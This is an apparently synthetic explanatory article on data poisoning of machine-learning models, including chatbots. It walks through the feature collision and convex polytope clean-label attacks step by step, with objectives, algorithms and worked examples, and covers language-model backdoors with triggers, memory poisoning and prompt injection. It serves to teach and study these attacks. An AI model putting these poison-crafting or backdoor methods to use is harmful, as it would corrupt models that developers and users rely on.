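# Data poisoning of generative chatbots, with the feature collision and convex polytope attacks

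## What is data poisoning, and where can it enter a chatbot's training?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts examples into a machine-learning model's training data, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Each such example is called a poison. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attacks to 2006, against software that detects computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. One such filter, SpamBayes, scored emails by their words. An attacker could send junk mail full of words that appear in legitimate mail. Once those messages entered the training set under the label "spam", the filter gave legitimate mail a higher spam score too, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) recount in *Dataset Security for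 Machine Learning*.

Generative chatbots learn from trillions of words, most of them from the public web, which is more than anyone can read. Much of the theory of poisoning comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The feature collision attack (2018) and the convex polytope attack (2019) were designed for these classifiers. Both alter pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and both exploit how the network represents images internally. It isn't obvious that a similar attack works on a model that writes text. Most experiments on language models use a cruder method, adding documents that plainly contain the behaviour the attacker wants.

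### Learning from bad data and reading bad data

The word "poisoning" is now also used for attacks that don't involve training. An adversarial input is a doctored input to a trained model, such as a photograph with a few pixels changed so that the model misclassifies it. In prompt injection, someone places instructions where the chatbot will read them, either in the conversation or in a web page or document that the chatbot fetches. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Neither attack changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.

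The distinction is less clear when the planted text persists. Many chatbots search an index of documents before they answer, and a false document in that index can distort answers as long as it stays there. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes this from conventional data poisoning because it doesn't require retraining the model. An assistant's memory can also hold planted text. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These entries carry over between conversations, but the user can delete them in the settings, unlike the effects of poisoned training data, which are not stored as separate entries in the model's parameters.

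Usage varies, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) groups corrupted training data and corrupted retrieval memory together. That may be sensible for a company that only wants to know why its support bot gives wrong answers, but the mechanisms differ. The model learns from poisoned data during training, whereas it reads a planted document while answering a question.

Data poisoning also differs from "model poisoning". In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reserve that term for attackers who alter the training procedure itself and give the victim a finished, tampered model. A data poisoner has less control, because the victim runs the training and the attacker supplies only some of the data.

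### How a chatbot is made, and who supplies the text

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces a few characters long, often a whole short word. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next and reduces the comparison to one number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

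Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9. The training software then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over batches of examples until the data or the budget runs out.

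Every example in a batch contributes to the training update, and the same arithmetic applies to poisoned and clean examples. A data poisoner can influence the model only through these updates. Some attacks target them directly. In gradient matching, the attacker crafts a poison whose training update points in the same direction as the update the attacker wants.

Developers rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from crawled sources and including a big collection of academic PDFs. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and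 question answering, and one to get the model used to long documents. Anyone who can publish a web page could in principle supply pretraining text. Goldblum and colleagues call it passive manipulation when an attacker leaves corrupted data on the web and waits for a crawler, and active manipulation when the attacker sends samples straight to whoever collects them.

A freshly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages that turn it into a useful assistant are called post-training, and the first is supervised fine-tuning. This stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. About 302,000 of them, one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public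 and ChatGPT, and about 7,000 more come from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), developers typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for such data, and attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting it.

In preference training, the next stage, each example holds two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer trains the model directly on these pairs. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores responses. Hired raters, volunteers or other models may make the judgments. A dishonest rater can poison the data without writing anything, by swapping "better" and "worse". The *Alignment Pretraining* recipe uses 150,000 pairs at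 this stage, so a few thousand swapped marks would be a noticeable share.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more probable. The scorer is either a reward model or a fixed rule that checks the answer, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains for the recipe used in earlier Olmo models. Because the model writes the responses it learns from, an outsider can't write them, but could tamper with the prompts, the answer keys and tests, or the preference data used to train the reward model.

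Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion post-training tokens for Olmo 3, against 5.93 trillion in pretraining, a ratio of about 1 to 130. Post-training is also usually said to be better guarded. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that arbitrary web participants cannot reach the later stages of training at all, which leaves pretraining as the way in for outsiders. That seems right for data written by contractors under supervision, although Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, and that the feasibility of this is less well studied. The claim seems too strong for a recipe that takes a seventh of its fine-tuning examples from public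 conversations. Still, WildChat users had only partial control over the data, because they wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the replies.

### A sheet of paper with a line on it

Feature collision and the convex polytope attack depend on how a classifier is built. Almost all of its layers make up the feature extractor, which turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of numbers that may be hundreds or thousands long. The last layer is linear. For each class $k$, it uses a list of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ to compute the score $w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

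Suppose there are just two classes, dog and fish, and the feature vector has just two numbers. Every picture is then a dot on a sheet of paper. The feature extractor determines where the dot lands, and a good one puts the dogs on the left and the fish on the right. The last layer draws a straight line between them, through the points where the two scores are equal:

$$(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{fish}})\cdot f(x) + (b_{\text{dog}} - b_{\text{fish}}) = 0$$

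Suppose an attacker wants the model to call one particular photograph of a fish a dog. That photograph is the target, and "dog" is the intended class. The target is not in the training data, and the attacker does not alter it. Instead, the attacker takes an ordinary picture of a dog, the base example, and changes it slightly to make a poison. The attack is called clean-label because the label "dog" still looks correct to a human inspector. But the change moves the picture's dot, and if it now sits close to the target's dot, a line that keeps the poison among the dogs may well put the target there too.

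The attack's success depends largely on which parts of the network the victim trains. Many developers take a public network, keep its feature extractor fixed and train only the last layer on their own data. The examples then keep their positions in feature space, and only the boundary between classes moves. In end-to-end training, all layers change, so the examples move too, and a carefully placed poison can drift away from its target.

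A language model is built the same way. Its input is the text so far, its classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, and its last layer gives each token a score that a formula then converts into a probability. But a reply of 300 tokens is 300 classifications in a row, each depending on the ones before, so the attacker has no single dot to capture. There is also no obvious way to make a "slight" change to a sentence. Fendley and colleagues point out that inserting one short word, such as "no", can reverse its meaning to a reader, so clean-label attacks on text usually swap in synonyms or rewrite whole sentences.

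### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

The crudest aim is general damage, a model that works worse for everyone, as with the spam filter. An attacker with one chosen target wants the model to behave normally on all other inputs, so that nobody has a reason to look for poison. A backdoor falls between these two aims. It is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, which can be a word, a string of characters or a situation. Ordinary testing can miss it, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. The trigger also has to be present when the model is used. An attacker who uses the chatbot directly can enter it, but one who wants to affect other people needs a trigger that those people will produce unprompted.

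*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goal into these three kinds. Fendley and colleagues argue that the vocabulary inherited from classifiers is too narrow for models that generate text, because an attacker may want to shift an idea in the output without seeking a particular wrong answer. They cite an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses in the fine-tuning data gave a model a political bias that extended beyond the questions in those examples. Such a bias can be called a backdoor whose trigger is the topic, though ordinary users regularly trigger it without knowing.

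Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing, with a grey range in between. White-box assumptions are seldom realistic, and researchers use them mainly to test the worst case. Commonly, an attacker with partial knowledge crafts the poison on a surrogate model that stands in for the victim's. The attacker hopes that if the surrogate gives the poison and the target similar features, the victim's model will too. Goldblum and colleagues consider this quite realistic when the victim starts from a standard public model, since the attacker can download the same one. Plainly written poison needs no surrogate, because its author only has to know what the model should learn.

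An attacker may be able to add whole examples, alter existing ones, or set labels, but few attackers can do all three. Someone who writes a web page controls all the text of one document and nothing else, while a preference rater controls only labels. Feature collision assumes an attacker who can alter images but not their labels, which an honest annotator assigns. Attackers might also delete examples, which Fendley and colleagues describe as understudied.

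### Counting success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. With a function $F$ that equals 1 when the behaviour is present in an output and 0 when it is not, the rate over $N$ test inputs is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\text{output}_i)$$

An attack's measured success depends on $F$. For an image classifier, $F$ only has to check whether the fish was classified as a dog. For text, someone has to decide what counts as success, and $F$ may be a graded score, such as how insulting a reply is. When Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, they measured the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. For a different backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish, they measured perplexity and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of success. Perplexity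 is high when a text is improbable under a language model. Results from two experiments are comparable only if they measure success in the same way.

A high success rate means little if the model has visibly broken, so experimenters also test the model on clean inputs. In the language-switching experiment, clean accuracy was the share of inputs without the trigger whose outputs stayed in the original language. Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs containing a string that resembles the trigger, to check that the backdoor responds to the trigger itself and not to any unusual string. Experimenters measure the success rate again after further training or a defence to see whether the attack lasts.

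The amount of poison can be stated as a rate or as a number, and the choice changes how dangerous an attack looks. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, counted in examples or in tokens. These two counts can differ widely when poisons are much longer or shorter than the average example. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. The largest model in their own study, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens. If the 0.1% is a share of tokens, the attacker needs 260 million of them, or about 155,000 documents of the study's average length, and needs more for larger models. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisons instead, a larger training set doesn't give this protection. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough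 for one simple backdoor at every model size they tried.

That backdoor only made models write gibberish, and the experimenters put the documents into the training data themselves. Other aims may need more poison or a different kind. A real attacker must also get the poison through crawlers and filters, and its effect must then survive post-training. Which conditions must hold for a few examples to change a model trained on billions?

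## How does a feature collision attack work?

An attacker who controls the labels can easily get one particular photograph of a fish classified as a dog by adding it to the training data with the label "dog". A model that fits its training data closely will reproduce that label. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to get nearly the same effect when an honest annotator assigns the labels. Their method, feature collision, produces an image that looks like a dog but has almost the same feature vector as the fish. For the last layer, training on this image with the label "dog" is almost equivalent to training on the fish with that label.

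The attacker in their study doesn't know the training data but knows the victim's network and its parameters, which is possible when the victim reuses a public network.

### The objective

Let $t$ be the target, $b$ the base example and $f(x)$ the feature vector of an image $x$. The poison $p$ is the image that minimises a sum of two squared distances:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

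The first term measures how far the image is from the target in feature space, and the second measures how far its pixels are from those of the base example. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. If $\beta$ is 0, the target itself is a perfect solution, but an annotator would label it "fish". If $\beta$ is very large, the solution is just the unaltered dog. The attacker needs a value in between, at which the image's features nearly match the target's and the image still looks like a dog. Such a value exists only if small changes to the pixels can produce large changes in the features.

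A tiny example shows how that can happen. Suppose an image has only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its feature vector is the single number $f(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$. The base example is $(0,0)$, with feature 0, and the target is $(5,0)$, with feature 5. With $\beta = 1$, the attacker minimises

$$(x_1 + 10x_2 - 5)^2 + x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $x_1 = r$ and $x_2 = 10r$, where $r = 5 - f(x)$ is the gap between the poison's feature and the target's. The poison's feature is then $r + 100r = 101r$, so $r = 5 - 101r$, which gives $r = 5/102$, or about 0.049. The poison is about $(0.049, 0.490)$, with a feature of 4.95. It is only 0.49 from the base example, while the target is 5 away. The target's feature comes entirely from its first pixel, but the second pixel has ten times as much effect, so a small change there produces almost the same feature. With $\beta = 100$,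 the poison's feature would be only about 2.5, half the target's.

Real networks are also much more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ran an earlier attack on an image classifier and measured how far it moved the altered training images. The images moved less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but a distance of the same order as that average when measured in feature space.

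### The algorithm

A real network's $f$ is far too complicated for anyone to solve the objective by hand, so the attacker starts from the base example and alternates between two steps. The forward step changes the pixels a little in the direction that brings the features closer to the target's:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|^2$$

This resembles a training update, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the pixels change. The number $\lambda$ is the step size. The backward step then pulls the result back towards the base example by taking a weighted average of the two:

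$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

In the two-pixel example, take $\lambda = 0.004$. The first forward step moves the image from $(0,0)$ to $(0.04, 0.4)$, which raises its feature from 0 to 4.04. The backward step divides both pixels by 1.004, which lowers the feature to 4.02. The feature is 4.79 after the second round and 4.94 after the third. The forward steps shrink as the feature approaches the target's, until each backward step exactly undoes the forward step before it.

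The procedure is an instance of forward-backward splitting, a general method that two of the attack's designers had helped to describe earlier. In that account, Goldstein, Studer and Baraniuk (2014), in *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting with a FASTA Implementation*, define the backward step for a penalty $g$ as the $x$ that minimises $\lambda g(x) + \frac{1}{2}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. For the penalty $\beta\|x-b\|^2$, this gives

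$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + 2\lambda\beta\, b}{1 + 2\lambda\beta}$$

The backward step in Shafahi and colleagues' paper omits the factor of 2, so their algorithm as written minimises the objective with a weight of $\beta/2$ instead of $\beta$. In the two-pixel example, it settles at a feature of about 4.975 instead of 4.951. The error hardly matters in practice, because the attacker adjusts $\beta$ until the poison looks right, but it matters when comparing values of $\beta$ between implementations.

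The step size has to be small enough. Goldstein and colleagues give a limit below which the method is sure to converge, about 0.0099 in the two-pixel example. Their guarantee assumes convex functions, where any local low point is also the lowest point overall. The feature distance in a neural network is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the attacker has to check the result. In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison's feature vector came within 3 units of the target's. They chose 3 because it was the smallest such distance between any two training images.

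### Why training on the poison captures the target

Before retraining, the victim's model would call the poison a fish, since its features lie among those of the fish. Training has to correct that apparent mistake. Let $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$, with $w = w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{fish}}$, be the dog score minus the fish score. The model answers "dog" when it is positive. If it currently gives the poison a probability $q$ of being a dog, one training step of size $\eta$ on the poison changes $w$ by

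$$\Delta w = 2\eta\,(1-q)\, f(p)$$

If we ignore the offsets, the target's score difference then changes by $2\eta(1-q)\,f(p)\cdot f(t)$. Because $f(p)$ and $f(t)$ are nearly equal, the poison's own score difference changes by almost exactly the same amount, so each step that moves the poison towards "dog" moves the target that way too. The factor $1-q$ explains how one image can matter among many. Once the model classifies the ordinary images confidently, their factors are close to 0 and they contribute little, while the poison's factor stays near 1 until the model starts to classify it as "dog".

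Whether the target ends up on the dog side depends on where training places the boundary. The poison and the target differ in score by $w\cdot(f(p)-f(t))$, which can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between the two feature vectors. So if the poison is on the dog side and is closer to the target than to the boundary, the target must be on the dog side too. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state the same condition in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Training doesn't guarantee this condition, because a boundary that leaves the poison only just on the dog side also classifies the training data correctly.

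The two-pixel example can fail this way. Suppose the poison has a feature of 4.95, all the other dogs in the training data have features near 0, and the nearest fish is at 5.6. A boundary halfway between the poison and that fish lies at about 5.28, so the model classifies the target, at 5, as a dog. If the training data also contains a fish at 4.97, the boundary must lie between 4.95 and 4.97, and the model still classifies the target as a fish. Zhu and colleagues show a two-dimensional case in which the two poisons are the closest training points to the target, but the best separating line still classifies the target correctly.

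### One poison against frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, an image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They froze its feature extractor, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and trained a new last layer from random starting values to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each. After removing duplicates of training images, they had 1,099 test images, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish. They targeted each test image once, using a single poison made from a test image of the other class, and retrained the last layer each time.

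The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, meaning that the model put the target in the intended class each time. Each trial used one poisoned example in a training set of 1,801, or about 0.06%. The poisoned models gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Overall test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the boundaries of the clean and poisoned models. It averaged 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the training data. They take this as a sign that the attack might work even if the victim trains the last layer poorly. A rotation this large need not misclassify many ordinary images, because with 2,048 dimensions the boundary can turn mainly in directions along which those images hardly differ. In two dimensions, the same rotation would probably misclassify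 a good many of them. Koh and Liang saw something similar in their attack, which pushed the altered image in a direction of low variance and caused the model to overfit in that direction.

Koh and Liang had attacked the same network on the same task, and their success rate with one image was 57%. Their method does not try to match features. It uses an influence function, an estimate of how a small change to one training image $z$ would alter the trained model's loss on the target:

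$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The rightmost factor describes how the image's training gradient changes with its pixels. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss over all $n$ examples, and its inverse converts that change into a shift in the trained parameters. The first factor converts the shift into a change in the target's loss. The attacker alters the pixels in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the model and repeats. This calculation accounts for the whole training set, whereas feature collision does not and relies on the last layer to fit whatever it receives.

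The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang flipped the classification of 335 of these (57%) by altering one training image. They flipped 77% with two altered images and all but one with ten. Comparing their 57% with the 100% that Shafahi and colleagues reached isn't quite fair. Koh and Liang altered images already in the training set and allowed only changes so small that the image was the same once its pixel values were rounded to the usual 256 levels. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and, in their main experiment, set no fixed limit on the change. They again reached 100% when they kept every pixel within 2 levels of the base example, but that limit is still looser than Koh and Liang's.

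Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate in general. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, some setting of the weights will fit every example, including a dog whose features lie in the middle of the fish. The victim's model was therefore bound to overfit, and feature collision depends on overfitting to the poison. When they added 900 cats as a third class, the attack still succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets. The extra class raised the number of examples to about 2,700 and the number of weights to 6,144, so the weights still outnumbered the examples.

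The attack seems to succeed less often when the developer has more data, but it can still work. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report that undefended feature collision succeeded in only 15–35% of trials, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and a feature extractor known to the attacker. The network and the limits on pixel changes also differed from those used in 2018, so the larger training set may not fully explain the lower success rate.

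### Why a single poison fails when all layers change

For end-to-end training, Shafahi and colleagues ran a smaller test on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Their network, a scaled-down version of the older AlexNet design, classified 74.5% of clean test images correctly. They then added poison to the trained network's training data and trained all its layers for ten more passes. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues later objected in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that this isn't transfer learning in the usual sense, because the network was retrained on images it had already learned from.

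The first trial used one poison, a frog image whose features in the original network almost perfectly matched those of the target, an airplane image. The algorithm had therefore worked, but after retraining, the boundary between the two classes had barely moved, the poison lay among the frogs again, and the target was still among the airplanes.

Feature collision exploits flaws in the feature extractor, so it works less well when the victim trains the whole model end to end. A frog with a few altered pixels has the features of an airplane only because the early layers respond too strongly to those pixels. If the features are frozen, training can't repair this flaw, so the last layer has to move its boundary. In end-to-end training, the early layers can change too, and they learn to treat the poison as a frog. Developers do this deliberately in adversarial training, a defence in which they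 train a model on doctored inputs with the correct labels to make it harder to fool. Training on a single poison has a similar but smaller effect.

### Blending in the target and using many poisons

To keep the poison and the target together, the attacker has to give them something in common that the early layers can't easily remove. Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base example before running the algorithm, a step they call watermarking:

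$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

Here $\gamma$ is the opacity of the copy. At 30%, a pixel with brightness 200 in the frog and 100 in the airplane becomes 170. The poison now contains traces of the airplane, and a network that learned to ignore them might also lose information it needs to recognise airplanes.

The attack also used many poisons, each made from a different base example. To resist them all, the network has to learn features that separate every poison from the target while keeping the target in its own class, and it often failed to do so. The boundary again moved by only fractions of a degree, but this time the poisons pulled the target's feature vector across it, into the region of the intended class. When the features are frozen, the boundary instead rotates to include the target.

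The attack succeeded more often as Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of poisons from 1 to 70, and less often when they lowered the opacity from 30% to 20%. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training examples, they got a bird classified as a dog in roughly 60% of 30 trials. They did not count a trial as a success if the bird was classified as something else, such as a cat. With so few trials, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

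The supplement to their paper describes removing one ingredient at a time from a successful attack on an airplane image. The attack failed without blending, without the optimisation that matches features, and when all 50 poisons were made from the same frog image. The last result fits the comparison with adversarial training, since the network only had to learn to recognise variations on one image. These results are useful evidence about the mechanism, but they come from a single target.

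Some targets are easier to attack than others. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, they succeeded 70% of the time, against 53% for random airplanes. Such outliers have few training images of their own class nearby to keep them correctly classified. The difference could be partly luck at these sample sizes, but a later study found a similar pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ranked test images by how reliably clean models recognised them during training. Feature collision with frozen features had a much lower average success rate on the most reliably recognised images than on the least. Xu and colleagues conclude that the average success rate over random targets is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones. They also found,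 in tests of gradient matching, that a model's confidence at the end of training poorly predicted which targets were hard, so the airplanes that Shafahi and colleagues chose may not have been the easiest targets.

Blending also makes the attack easier to see. According to Shafahi and colleagues, a 30% copy is often hard to recognise in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, while a 50% copy is noticeable. They concede that their frog images blended with airplanes don't always look clean, though their dog images blended with birds look better. Even without blending, the attack can visibly alter an image, because the objective discourages large pixel changes but doesn't forbid them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the attack, it made one image of a cat unrecognisable. A clean-label attack relies on annotators giving the poisoned image its original label, but they may well discard an image they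 can't recognise.

All the 2018 results come from small classification tasks in which the attacker crafted the poison using the victim's own network. A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space may not collide with it in another's, so Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target with several poisons instead of trying to make each one collide with it.

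## How does a convex polytope attack work?

A simpler way to attack an unknown network is to keep using feature collision but match the target's features in several surrogate models at once. Zhu and colleagues found two faults in this approach.

One problem with feature collision is that the target shows through in the poison. The attack pulls every entry of the feature vector towards the target's value, and each extra surrogate adds another set of conditions. Often the only pixel changes that come close to satisfying them all make the target visible in the image. In one example, the target was a fish and the base examples were photographs of hooks. A fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another, which an annotator would notice.

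The other fault is that even a match in every surrogate often fails to carry over to the victim's network. More surrogates would help, but memory limits how many the attacker can use. Transfer is harder for poisoning than for altering an input to a finished model, whose decision boundary is fixed, because the poisoner has to anticipate a boundary that doesn't exist until the victim has trained on the poison.

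Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a looser condition that the poisons could meet as a group.

### Surrounding the target

A convex combination of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their convex combinations. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three points that don't lie on one line is a filled triangle. A convex polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points in any number of dimensions.

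Proposition 1 in Zhu and colleagues' paper says that two statements are equivalent:

- Every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in the intended class also puts the target there.
- The target's feature vector lies in the convex hull of the poisons' feature vectors.

To prove that the second statement implies the first, suppose the target lies in the hull, so that $f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j)$ for some weights $c_j$. Let $s(x) = w\cdot f(x) + d$ be the intended class's score minus the score of any other class. Because the weights add up to 1, the offset $d$ can go inside the sum:

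$$s(t) = w\cdot\sum_j c_j f(p_j) + d = \sum_j c_j\,\big(w\cdot f(p_j) + d\big) = \sum_j c_j\, s(p_j)$$

If the classifier puts every poison in the intended class, every $s(p_j)$ is positive, and so is their weighted average $s(t)$. The same argument holds when the intended class is compared with any other class, so the classifier puts the target in the intended class too.

For the other direction, suppose the target lies outside the hull. Let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to $f(t)$, and let $v = u - f(t)$. The straight path from $u$ to any poison $f(p_j)$ stays inside the hull, so the squared distance to $f(t)$ can't start to decrease along it. Its initial rate of change, $2v\cdot(f(p_j)-u)$, is therefore at least zero. So $v\cdot f(p_j)$ is at least $v\cdot u$ for every poison, while $v\cdot f(t)$ is smaller than $v\cdot u$ by $\|v\|^2$. A boundary perpendicular to $v$, halfway between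 $u$ and $f(t)$, then has all the poisons on one side and the target on the other. A linear classifier with this boundary can accept every poison and reject the target, so the first statement is false.

For example, suppose the target is at $(0,0)$ in a two-dimensional feature space. Two poisons at $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(-0.1, 0.3)$ are each only about 0.32 away. But the closest point to the target on the segment between them is $(0, 0.3)$, and the line $y = 0.15$ separates both poisons from the target.

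Suppose the poisons are instead at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, more than six times as far from the target. A linear classifier gives the point $(x,y)$ the score difference $ax + by + d$, so the poisons get $-2a+d$ and $2a+d$. If both are positive, so is their average $d$, which is the target's score difference, so no straight line can separate the target from these two poisons.

### When the target is only near the hull

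The guarantee applies only if the classifier puts all the poisons in the intended class. Zhu and colleagues assume the victim trains until the model fits its training data closely. They argue that this is rational because accuracy on new data often keeps improving after the training loss levels off.

The target must also lie exactly in the hull, and in an unseen network it almost never will. The hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, while the feature vector of a common image network such as ResNet-18 has 512. In the example, the hull of the two distant poisons is a line segment. If the victim's network puts the target at $(0,-0.1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the line $y=-0.05$ separates the target from both poisons.

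Being near the hull can still be enough. Suppose the target lies at a distance $r$ from the point of the hull with weights $c_j$. The bound that applied to a single poison now gives

$$s(t) \;\ge\; \sum_j c_j\, s(p_j) - \|w\|\,r$$

The target therefore receives the intended class if every poison is on the intended class's side of the boundary and more than $r$ away from it. Feature collision requires the target to be within $r$ of one particular poison, while a convex polytope attack only requires it to be within $r$ of some point of the hull, which is a larger region. Zhu and colleagues argue that this lets the attack tolerate more difference between the surrogates and the victim's network.

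### The objective and the algorithm

The attacker chooses $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and, for each of $m$ surrogates, a set of weights. Writing $f_i$ for the feature extractor of surrogate $i$, the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\|f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(p_j)\right\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each surrogate. No pixel of a poison may differ from the same pixel in its base example by more than a fixed limit $\epsilon$. The numerator is the squared distance $r^2$ in surrogate $i$. The denominator puts the surrogates on a common scale so that a network with large feature values doesn't dominate the sum.

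Each surrogate has its own weights for averaging the poisons' features, which makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose there are two surrogates, each feature is a single number, and the target's feature is 4 in both. Two poisons have features 3 and 7 in the first surrogate, and 2 and 6 in the second. Weights of ¾ and ¼ give an average of 4 in the first surrogate, and equal weights give 4 in the second. The loss is zero, although neither poison's feature matches the target's in either surrogate.

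The attacker has to find the weights and the pixels together. Zhu and colleagues alternate between them, in rounds of three steps:

1. Hold the images fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the poisons' feature vectors, the algorithm repeats $c \leftarrow \Pi\big(c - \alpha A^\top(Ac - f_i(t))\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list that is non-negative and adds up to 1. This is forward-backward splitting again, applied to the weights instead of the pixels.
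2. Hold the weights fixed and change the pixels by one gradient step. The algorithm takes only one because each step requires a pass through every surrogate.
3. Clip the images, which means moving any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

After the first round, each search for weights starts from the weights found in the previous round. The experiments used at most 4,000 rounds, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 of the usual 256 levels.

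The surrogates are only a small sample of the networks the victim might have. To widen the sample without using more memory, Zhu and colleagues turned on dropout while crafting the poison. Dropout, normally used during training to reduce overfitting, switches off each neuron at random with probability $q$ and multiplies the outputs of the rest by $1/(1-q)$ to keep the expected output the same. This randomly altered each surrogate in every round, so the poisons had to surround the target in many slightly different feature spaces. In a plot of the loss for one target, dropout lowered the loss on the victims' networks for both attacks, and by more for the convex polytope attack.

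### Five poisons against frozen features

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the victims' networks and the surrogates on 48,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They took 500 of the remaining 2,000 images, 50 per class, as the victim's fine-tuning set. The attacker made five poisons from ship images in this set, so 1% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The aim was to get one photograph of a frog classified as a ship. They repeated the attack for 50 different frog photographs, always starting from the same five ship images.

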